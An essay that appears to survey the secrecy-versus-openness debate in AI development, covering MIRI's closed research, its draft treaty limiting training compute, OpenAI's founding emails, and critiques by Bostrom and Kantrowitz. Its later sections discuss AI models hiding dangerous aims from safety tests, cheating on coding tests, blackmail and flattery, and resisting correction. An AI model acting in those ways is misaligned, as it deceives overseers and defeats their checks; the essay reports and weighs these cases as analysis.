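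The failure might have been worth publishing, because a researcher who has the same idea in 2030 can't look up what MIRI tried or where it went wrong. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that secrecy could lead other people to duplicate MIRI's discoveries. It could just as easily lead them to repeat its failed approaches.

MIRI still published some research. Its policy allowed publication when the researchers all agreed that their work should obviously be public, and Evan Hubinger joined the institute on the understanding that he would continue publishing by default. In 2020 he released an overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. MIRI considered two pieces of theory its most interesting public work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism,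 a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered.

These publications show that MIRI was still producing research, but they are a poor guide to the quality of the work it withheld. MIRI itself cautioned that its public output was not representative of its research as a whole.

### Judging work that outsiders can't see

The loss of donations that Soares feared did not happen immediately. MIRI (2019) credited "huge donor support" with helping it double its alignment research team over the previous two years, although about half of that period was before the policy. By the end of 2020 it had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser. But donors who couldn't read the main research had to rely on MIRI's older papers, its reputation, and their trust in Soares and Yudkowsky, so their donations are weak evidence that the hidden work was good.

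Some of the frustration came out later, in a LessWrong argument about a disappointed donor. One commenter suggested that the donor could fairly be angry because, as that commenter saw it, Yudkowsky had run out of workable alignment plans by 2015 and had not said so until 2022. Another replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a workable plan, so he had nothing to disclose. They were arguing about whether MIRI's leaders thought the research would succeed, and MIRI could have published that estimate without revealing any technical ideas.

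A critic made a similar point in the comments under MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, the institute's first in six years. The critic asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. For any projects that might be too dangerous to describe, the critic suggested MIRI could still give the hours worked, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effects it had had. The critic thought secrecy might be acceptable when asking a few large donors for money, but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

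A MIRI employee answered that the critic was making too much of secrecy. The employee said the institute didn't publish exhaustive lists because it wanted to be free to try odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee accepted that donors who wanted a specific, measurable product should give less to MIRI.

The critic replied that other charities with equally varied projects still manage to explain their successes and failures, and asked which of MIRI's projects had been "home runs" and how MIRI knew. In the employee's personal view, the older mathematical research and the 2025 book were both great successes, while the closed research push was "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee added that MIRI's staff seemed to be about right when they estimated a project's chances of working out.

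Outsiders could check that last claim fairly easily if MIRI kept a dated list of its forecasts and published the outcomes. If it gave ten projects a 20% chance each, about two should have succeeded, and readers could check this without knowing what the projects were. The employee gave no such figures. MIRI's own premises gave it good reason to hide technical ideas, but they don't explain why it can't publish a record of its forecasts and their outcomes.

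### Why a closed laboratory was no longer enough

The withheld research was connected to the closed AGI project MIRI had in mind in 2017. Soares wrote in the 2018 post that he was not keen to push MIRI's unfinished ideas on anyone unless a project came along that was committed to the common good, had an adequate attitude to security and was seriously interested in this kind of research. The project would provide secrecy and a lead over its rivals, while MIRI would contribute some of the understanding needed to build a safe system. When the research failed, a careful laboratory could still have kept its secrets and its lead, but MIRI no longer had a promising method for it to use in the time gained.

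Yudkowsky's estimate of the time needed to make superhuman AI safe had also grown far beyond any plausible lead. In 2017, he had called a two-year lead adequate. In his March 2023 article in *TIME*, he wrote that researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to that year's systems, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. By "safe" he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone.

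He added that researchers could not learn from a serious mistake, because they would be dead. A closed laboratory does not solve this problem and may make it slightly worse, since fewer people could notice an error before the one attempt that has to succeed.

Moving the work to a more trustworthy institution wouldn't help either if nobody knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's international agreement, considered a joint global project and rejected it for now. They wrote that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimated that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

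MIRI turned to a halt even though it saw no easy way to get one. Malo Bourgon explained in his 2024 strategy update that the institute had long put more hope in a technical solution because a worldwide agreement was so obviously difficult. Even after the public mood changed in 2023, Bourgon thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but he thought the other plans were worse.

### The *TIME* article and the book

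Yudkowsky wrote the *TIME* article in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He thought six months was far too short. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of AI chips and stop all large training runs, indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted them to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and to lower that limit as training methods became more efficient. He said he might allow an exception for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

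The passage on enforcement drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wanted countries to track every AI chip sold and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if the country that owned it had not joined the agreement. He wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of one to stop large training runs. He did not propose using nuclear weapons against data centres, but he was asking governments to risk nuclear war, which everyone recognises as a catastrophe, to prevent an extinction that many experts consider unlikely.

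The case for a halt depends heavily on how likely disaster is. In a LessWrong discussion of the article, one reader put the risk at about 1% and feared that a ban would delay life-extending medicine by years or decades. Someone else replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. Another reader doubted that anyone would learn much during a thirty-year pause, because engineers usually improve things by building them and watching them fail.

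That last objection is serious. Yudkowsky answers that learning about superintelligence this way is too dangerous, but he still needs some other way for people to learn. Experiments on existing models might be enough, or they might miss the problems that appear only in more capable systems. He would prefer to wait for people with enhanced intelligence, but that is not a quick solution.

Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares made the same demand to a far larger audience. When the book launched, MIRI published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. The draft acknowledges that its writers were not policymakers and did not know international law well. Yudkowsky and Soares worked on it with MIRI's governance team, which then developed it into the fuller agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025.

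### The limits in the draft agreement

The November draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. Their main limits are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may do it without approval. |
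| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer must report its code and data beforehand, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Countries must prevent it. |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Countries must prevent it. |
| Owning linked AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | The owner must keep them in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. |

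The authority running the agreement could make exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. People could also keep using existing models.

These are strict limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much training as the ceiling allows. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than ten times the permitted amount, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The separate limit on further training is partly a response to open-weight models, which governments can't withdraw. Scher and colleagues would settle for preventing anyone from improving those models much.

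The chip limit and the training limits work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, sixteen would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A person with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore break the lower limit quite easily but would find the upper one impractical to break.

Better algorithms would gradually undo this arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, the sixteen chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24-FLOP model in 81 days two years from now, and in nine days four years from now, instead of the two years it would take today. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the network design behind modern language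 models. It cut the required computation by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the estimated rate.

For this reason the draft also restricts research. Countries would have to prevent work that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the computing power it needs. They would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many small sites. An international office would decide whether each restricted topic could continue under supervision or had to stop. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish research on topics that had to stop. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

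An earlier version, the treaty on the book's website, goes further. Its *Article VIII* restricts research on any improvement to the methods behind leading models that makes them more capable or efficient, along with all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November draft narrows this to "significant" gains toward superintelligence and "dramatic" savings in computing power. Researchers in harmless fields would have less to fear from the newer wording, but officials would have to decide what counts as significant, probably before anyone knew where the research was leading, a difficulty Soares faced with probability theory in 2018.

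The agreement could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a globally monitored AI project was ready to proceed carefully. The plan therefore ends with a version of the careful project, under the kind of government control that Yudkowsky warned against in 2017.

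### Secrecy under a treaty

A halt removes one of the main reasons for secrecy, since no laboratory is supposed to have a lead to protect, but the danger from published ideas remains. An algorithm that makes training cheaper would weaken the treaty everywhere at once, and governments could not take it back once it was published. Scher and colleagues therefore want secure channels for researchers to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident, and officials who can keep those discoveries from spreading.

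Their main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. AI ideas would probably be harder to contain than bomb designs, since many more people work on AI and a small group could test some ideas on ordinary computers.

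The rules for testing models resemble MIRI's 2018 policy in keeping details secret by default, but a public international authority would apply them instead of a private research institute. As MIRI summarises the rules, the authority could share summaries of its tests, but it would keep the details secret unless its director thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction.

Other parts of the agreement would require extensive disclosure, at least between governments. Countries would have to register their large chip clusters and update the list every 90 days. Developers would show inspectors their code and training data, but inspectors could not take copies away. Employees could report violations despite confidentiality agreements.

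Whatever inspectors learn might help a country that later leaves the agreement. Under *Article IV* of the website version, the authority would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Under the November draft, it would pass everything it learns to the United States and China so that each can check on the other. That would make cheating harder, but it would also give the two countries best placed to build superintelligence a detailed view of each other's permitted work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks and accept it.

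If Yudkowsky was right to doubt that 150 employees could keep a secret, a country would struggle to hide a large project that such a treaty forbade, especially if other countries offered asylum to anyone who reported it. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000, and think the number critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. But leaks would also make a forbidden algorithm hard to contain once someone had found it. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

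### The demand for a ban in 2026

Yudkowsky now spends much of his effort persuading the public and politicians. On the book's anniversary, he and Soares were still warning that superintelligence was getting closer. MIRI wrote in its 2025 appeal that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable influence on their thinking. MIRI did not name them, and it had an interest in reporting good news to donors.

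Part of what Yudkowsky asks for has since reached Congress. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that Sanders made the case again in a Senate speech in early December. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

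Sanders's reasoning requires much less certainty than Yudkowsky's. A national law would be far less effective than the treaty, because it would leave Chinese companies free to catch up. However, MIRI expects governments to reach a full agreement in stages, starting with domestic monitoring of chips and research, and limited information exchanges between the United States and China.

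## The case against secrecy

Many people who reject closed development agree with Yudkowsky that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. While he mostly fears a careless group running a system that nobody can control, they tend to fear a small group that fully controls its system and answers to no one, or a secretive laboratory whose mistakes outsiders cannot catch.

### OpenAI and the fear of a monopoly

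In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to build it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a LessWrong user compiled from court documents and OpenAI's posts. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it would be really bad news if Google's DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

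Altman, Musk and several researchers launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on the day of the launch, and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted it a day later. By June 2026, the copy on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) no longer included "safely". Somebody may have removed the word within days, because *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted the shorter version six days after the launch.

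Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that they preferred many AIs to a few. When Levy asked whether free software would also empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor. He said nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI if its owner was malicious or the system itself went wrong.

OpenAI's leaders later applied this argument to one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", but that the company structure he was negotiating would let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Their willingness to risk their main donor's support is decent evidence that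 they meant what they said about power.

Alexander thought they were guarding against the wrong danger. He imagined wealthy idealists in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invented a bomb that anyone could build from car parts and posted the instructions to every household. A slight error in assembly would blow up the hemisphere. In his version of the AI race, Dr. Good tests a system for as long as safety requires, while Dr. Amoral wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work before the tests are done, Dr. Amoral downloads it and switches it on.

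Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But he thought competitors and governments could also keep a powerful company in check under those conditions. Competitors had caught up with Microsoft, and governments break up companies that grow too powerful. He argued that a company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too quickly for officials to react, and that publishing the research would then also arm people who actually meant harm.

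This reply is weaker when the monopolist is a government, since no higher authority can break it up. Alexander also found a world ruled by Google quite tolerable compared with human extinction. But the case for closure also depends on how much it changes the probability of each outcome. Suppose, using invented figures, that closing the field lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 8% but raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship from 5% to 15%. Closure would then be worthwhile only if extinction were more than five times as bad as the dictatorship. Many people would say it is, but someone who expected closure to reduce the risk of extinction by much less could reasonably oppose it.

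A developer can also have too much power without ruling anything. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter complained that OpenAI's restrictions on its language model GPT-3 had made users lose trust in AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The commenter wrote that most of them had switched to alternatives based on GPT-J, an open model that some people ran on their own computers. The harm was small, but a company that supplied the AI for schools, courts and newspapers could impose its rules on them just as easily.

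Yudkowsky answers that nobody can be a dictator with an AGI that nobody can control. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that the notion of "open AI" sounded to him like "the worst possible strategy for making the game board as unplayable as possible". If he is right about alignment, it hardly matters who owns the first AGI. But ownership becomes extremely important if developers solve alignment, and his closed project would then depend on the good character of a few people. He saw this in 2017 and so demanded trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, but he proposed no way for outsiders to enforce either.

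### Planning to become less open

OpenAI's founders never intended to release everything. In June 2015 Altman expected an ongoing conversation about which work to open-source. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

On 2 January 2016 an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Sutskever largely accepted Alexander's reasoning and replied that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after somebody had built it, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he wrote, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after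 Musk sued the company, as evidence that he had never thought its mission required open-sourcing AGI.

Brockman took a similar position in March 2016, when a *Wired* fact checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He proposed to answer that doing so seemed best in the short term, and that OpenAI might later delay sharing a dangerous technology but would always give away the benefits.

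By 2018 some people close to OpenAI doubted that openness weakened Google at all. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, told Musk that a rival could copy any published algorithm almost immediately and run it on far more computers. OpenAI had been founded to prevent a monopoly, but if it kept publishing without enough money to compete, it might be helping Google, the most likely monopolist, "for free".

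In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom identified another difficulty with opening early and closing later. The early openness might do little harm, because the results will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. But a project that can close whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI's plan would have stopped sharing the science at about the time a monopoly first became possible, which from Yudkowsky's point of view would also have been too late.

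### Bostrom on time and competition

Bostrom thought the effect of openness depended on the time frame. In the near term, he expected almost any kind of openness to do good, because free software and published algorithms let more people use existing techniques. He made exceptions for things like the code for autonomous weapons.

Over the medium term, openness may lead companies to invest less in research because competitors can copy the results, but it also reduces duplicated research and spending on patent disputes. Bostrom's best guess was that a laboratory that chose to be more open would speed up AI progress, particularly if it worked on basic theory. He could not tell whether a law or professional norm pushing every developer toward openness would do the same.

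Whether faster progress is good in the long run depends partly on whose interests count. By Bostrom's figure, almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want life-extending technology soon. Avoiding extinction should matter much more to someone who gives future generations equal weight. Bostrom expected small increases in openness to speed up progress only modestly, though, and was more concerned about their effect on competition.

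If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from computing power and data, so more developers reach the front at the same time. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, feared that a developer who stopped for, say, six months of safety work would then lose the lead to somebody less careful. A developer with close rivals would also fall behind by using a safe AI that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to OpenAI, arguing that its arrival gave DeepMind a close competitor and that its publications could help others that took safety less seriously.

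Openness makes it less likely that one developer keeps all the benefits of AI, which Bostrom counted in its favour, but it can also help a small group win. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers, ten others have 10 each, and all researchers are equally productive. If everything except one final insight is public, the big laboratory has a 50% chance of finding it first and each small one has a 5% chance. If every laboratory must make ten such discoveries for itself, the big one works ten times as fast as any other and will almost certainly win. So secrecy tends to favour large companies and governments, while openness gives a tiny and unaccountable team a real chance. This holds only if progress is limited by ideas. If it is limited by computing power, openness favours whoever can buy the most of it.

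Bostrom also doubted Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and AIs that restrained one another would not necessarily protect people. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them. He thought a world with a way to make binding global decisions might be safer than one with many independent powers, especially if a future weapon proves much easier to use than to defend against.

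His conclusions varied with the kind of information. For the long term, they were roughly as follows.

| What a developer discloses | Main benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | One group is less likely to monopolise AI | Rivals draw level, so nobody can afford to pause |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Outsiders can help make systems safe | The disclosure may give away too much about the system |
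| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | Little |

Bostrom's analysis supports much of Yudkowsky's case against publishing science and code near the end of the AI race. It gives less support to secrecy years earlier. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, and he had no data on how much a given publication makes a race closer.

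### How secrecy can spoil an institution

Secrecy may also make a project worse at its own work. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at Dartmouth College, made this argument about military technology in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). He defined openness as "public access to the information needed for the making of public decisions". He acknowledged that openness gives adversaries useful information, but thought a society usually gains more strength from it than it loses.

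He begins his explanation with how mistakes are corrected. Anyone can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing an important person, but powerful people sometimes cherish an error because their prestige, budget or career depends on it. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at conferences, and call on experts from anywhere. In a secret project, they can appeal only to their colleagues and superiors, so the dispute becomes a political battle fought in technical language. Secrecy also hides waste and delay from the people who would complain about them.

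Kantrowitz thought this happened gradually. When a normally open society turns to secrecy in an emergency, its scientists still have good habits, and the emergency discourages them from abusing secrecy for personal advancement. He thought this explained why secrecy had worked in the Second World War. He was convinced that "the results would have been quite different" if the United States had entered the war with a mature secrecy system and the corruption that comes with one. Secrecy is therefore tempting, because everyone can see its early gains but not the damage building up.

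Kantrowitz gave few examples. One concerned Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. Inman objected to open research on cryptography because a few mathematicians without access to the agency's secrets might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz inferred that even a small open programme could find things that those countries' secret programmes had missed. The inference is clever, but Inman was worried that adversaries would read the results, and Yudkowsky has the same worry about AI papers.

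The history of nuclear weapons supports the claim that temporary secrecy tends to last. J. Robert Oppenheimer introduced formal secrecy rules at the Los Alamos laboratory in November 1943 and promised to make them as little of a burden as possible. Officials reconsidered the rules after the war, but "the practice of classification continued", as Edward Teller recalled in a passage quoted in *Secrecy versus Openness*. Even Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued in 1989 for keeping fewer secrets and limiting how long they lasted, in *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*.

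Needless secrecy can also make an institution lose the public's trust. According to *Security Classification of Information*, such secrecy probably did much to destroy the credibility of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had kept quiet about radioactive fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s. An AI regulator that kept its test results secret could lose trust in the same way, and would then find it much harder to convince people of a real danger.

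None of this shows that secret organisations inevitably decline. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, and the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking codes, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop many products in secret, although customers eventually find out whether they work.

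Yudkowsky could also say that his closed project would end before the decay set in. One commenter in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* similarly wrote that organisations tend to become corrupt over time but that this matters less over a short period. This is a fair defence of a laboratory that needs two or three years of secrecy, but a poor one of the treaty that MIRI now wants, under which officials might spend decades deciding which research is too dangerous to publish. If they mistakenly banned harmless research, the scientists who could correct them might not be allowed to see the reasons for the ban.

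### What a closed laboratory can hide

Some critics want outsiders to be able to see what AI laboratories are doing. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, took this position in a reply to Alexander, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He wanted people to know how AI works and what its owners use it for, and he hoped to turn public opinion overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale AI projects. He supported open-source AI as part of this, so he would have disclosed methods as well as risks.

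Bostrom gave a good reason to think that safety work needs outsiders more than capabilities research does. A team that overestimates its system's abilities soon finds out when the system fails, but one that overestimates the system's safety may not find out until an accident. Outsiders can question the team's confidence, and they have less to gain from a fast release. Bostrom added that the opposite holds for an unusually careful and public-spirited group, which outsiders might make less careful, though most laboratories would probably like to think they fit that description.

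By 2025 some people in AI safety also worried about laboratories that hand over most of their research to AI systems. Human researchers resign, talk to friends and sometimes report wrongdoing, but AI systems can't leave, and their owner can read everything they write and erase their memories. A few people might direct thousands of these systems and make rapid progress without outsiders knowing, and the company could sell weaker models to pay its bills. An employee who raised the alarm might need records of the system's work to be believed, because the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. The project would still need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, but the photographs wouldn't show what the computers were doing.

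Yudkowsky doesn't defend this kind of concealment, and he criticised OpenAI's silence about its agents. He and his critics therefore agree more about disclosing accidents and dangerous abilities than the word "closed" suggests.

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, tried to work out what to publish and what to keep private. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. Following Bostrom, she thought openness about strategy was likely to be beneficial, while openness about technology could be dangerous in the long run. She thought both complete secrecy and complete openness would be really bad.

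Krakovna would have shared papers and data fairly freely, because researchers need them and can't easily rebuild a system from them. She would never have released all the code needed to run an AGI, since anyone with enough computing power could start the system and it might copy itself across the internet. But she was willing to publish some of the code, such as the objective function, which specifies what the system tries to achieve. The public could then check whether that goal reflected society's values, while the developer withheld the code that makes the system good at achieving it.

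Parts of this compromise are less convincing now. Karpathy's 2018 email contradicts her view of papers, at least for rivals as rich as Google. Her proposal for the objective function assumes that the function states the system's goals, but a modern language model's objective may be little more than predicting the next word or scoring well with graders. Her broader idea of joint guidelines, with different rules for different kinds of information, doesn't depend on either assumption.

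In practice, methods and risks are hard to separate. When a company announces that its model can break into well-protected computers, the announcement warns potential victims but also shows competitors that such a model is possible, which Yudkowsky would count as a loss to the timeline commons. Bostrom noted that openness about capabilities would help a government see when to take over a leading project, which Yudkowsky regarded as a danger in 2017. He now wants governments to stop these projects, so he has more reason to want them to know what the models can do.

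Outsiders also need some technical access to check what a company tells them about safety. Confidential inspection, as in MIRI's draft agreement, can give them that access without making the method public. This satisfies the demand for scrutiny only if the inspectors are competent and the public trusts them, so Kantrowitz's worry still applies, though less strongly.

### Whether secrets keep, and what openness buys

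Others object that secrecy won't work. Employees change jobs, spies steal files, and several teams working on the same problem often find the same answer. If a secret lasts only a few weeks, the laboratory loses outside criticism and gains almost nothing.

Yudkowsky would agree that secrets leak, which is why he wanted need-to-know groups, but a delay of several months could be enough for his purposes. To defeat his argument, critics have to show that the delays are too short to matter. How long such secrets have lasted is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between ideas and model weights.

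The objection is also hard to reconcile with the fear of monopoly. If good ideas spread within weeks whatever anyone does, no laboratory can use them to dominate the world for long. Alexander made a similar point about the atomic bomb, which the United States monopolised only briefly before the Soviet Union stole the design. A critic can hold both views by arguing that ideas leak while computing power stays concentrated. But then publishing the ideas does little to spread power, which is roughly what Karpathy told Musk.

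Open safety research is easier to defend. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and no laboratory gains if its competitor's system kills everyone. MIRI was less sure in 2018, when Soares feared that a theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful systems. Bostrom also thought that opening up the whole field to help safety researchers would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety researchers already share most of their work.

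Open weights, unlike access through a website, let safety researchers look inside the network, change it and see how its behaviour changes, without asking its maker's permission. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A small university group may have no other way to do this work on a large model. But open weights also let anyone else remove the safeguards.

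MIRI's draft agreement tolerates existing open models, so Yudkowsky's objection to open weights is mainly about future ones. A habit of releasing models could be hard to break when they become more dangerous. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought OpenAI had encouraged researchers to disapprove of anyone who withheld results or weights, and feared that laboratories would be under pressure to publish just when they most needed to be careful. Bostrom saw an advantage in the same habit, because developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners.

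Another commenter in that discussion argued that publishing could directly reduce the pressure to race. A laboratory that can't see what its competitors are doing has to assume the worst and hurry. If competitors always publish their work, including model weights, the laboratory knows it can catch up within weeks or months, so it has time to work on alignment. The commenter compared this to the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which relied on each side being able to check on the other.

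But those treaties didn't require either country to publish its weapon designs. A second participant replied that the leading laboratories should share information with one another when AGI is close, but that sharing it with the world would bring in many more contenders. The first answered that competitors who had never trusted each other with GPT-3 were unlikely to start with an AGI. The second said a company could keep GPT-3's weights from the public and still trust DeepMind or Anthropic with them, because one untrustworthy person is enough to make a public release a bad idea.

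## Evidence on the premises that divide the two sides

Yudkowsky's closed project makes sense only if four things are true: alignment is so difficult that developers can't repair a serious failure afterwards, leaked ideas save rivals a lot of time, the laboratory can keep its secrets, and its leaders spend the time they gain on safety. The case for a worldwide ban depends mostly on the difficulty of alignment, so it could hold even if no laboratory can keep a secret.

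### Whether alignment has to work the first time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can train an AI to behave well without giving it the motives they want. Their main analogy is biological evolution. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours survival and reproduction would have struggled to predict people's enjoyment of ice cream or peacocks' enormous tails. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect gradient descent to leave an AI with complicated preferences that nobody chose and that happen to produce good behaviour during training. Those preferences would start to matter once the AI had enough power to act on them in ways its makers never tested.

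They also think developers get only one real attempt. Engineers can test and alter a weak AI and recover from their mistakes. But their method must then work on an AI strong enough to kill everyone and resist correction, and if it fails, nobody can try another. They think slow progress would not remove this difficulty. They compare AI development to raising hostile dragons, which will kill their keepers when fully grown, however long they take to grow up.

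In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run the start-up Mechanize, reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly. They think it more closely resembles human learning. In their example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too.

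This weakens the analogy considerably, because the failures of a crude tool are weak evidence about a precise one. But precision helps only if training rewards a good motive more than a convincing imitation. Suppose a company rewards a programming system whenever its code passes certain tests. A system that aims at working software and one that aims only at passing the tests will earn the same score until someone catches the second one cheating. The book's online appendix lists what looks like a mild case of this, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. The moneylending example also assumes a human brain with a strong inclination to fit in, whereas a network starts as random numbers.

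The network then learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and Barnett and colleagues think the results are recognisably human. The appendix offers blackmail, flattery and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" as evidence of alien drives, but people do all of these things. One reader of the essay replied that driving users to suicide was at least a "somewhat" alien kind of evil. Another pointed out that anyone who argues instead that human-like motives are dangerous is making a different argument, which needs its own defence. That is fair, but an AI with a human appetite for power and far more than human ability could also be lethal. It would be harder to argue that disaster was nearly certain, though, since human motives include a good deal of kindness.

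The most damaging objection to the book is that its theory makes no testable predictions about present systems. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison everyone.

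A calculation with invented figures shows why it is a mistake to count only the failures. Suppose someone puts the chance that present training methods produce dangerous aims at 50%, and a safety test finds deception in 80% of models that have such aims and 40% of models that don't. If the test finds deception, the chance of dangerous aims rises to 67%, and if it finds none, the chance falls to 25%. Now suppose that models with dangerous aims are good at hiding them, so the test finds deception in only 50% of those models. Finding deception then raises the chance to just 56%, and finding none lowers it to 45%. Someone who thinks clever systems would hide their aims can therefore discount good behaviour, but must also discount much of the bad behaviour in the book's appendix.

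The theory can still make testable predictions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, unwanted aims should keep appearing in new models despite companies' efforts to remove them, and more capable models should act on those aims in new ways. If Barnett and colleagues are right, these problems should become rarer as companies release models, notice faults and correct them. They credit this process with making OpenAI's models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

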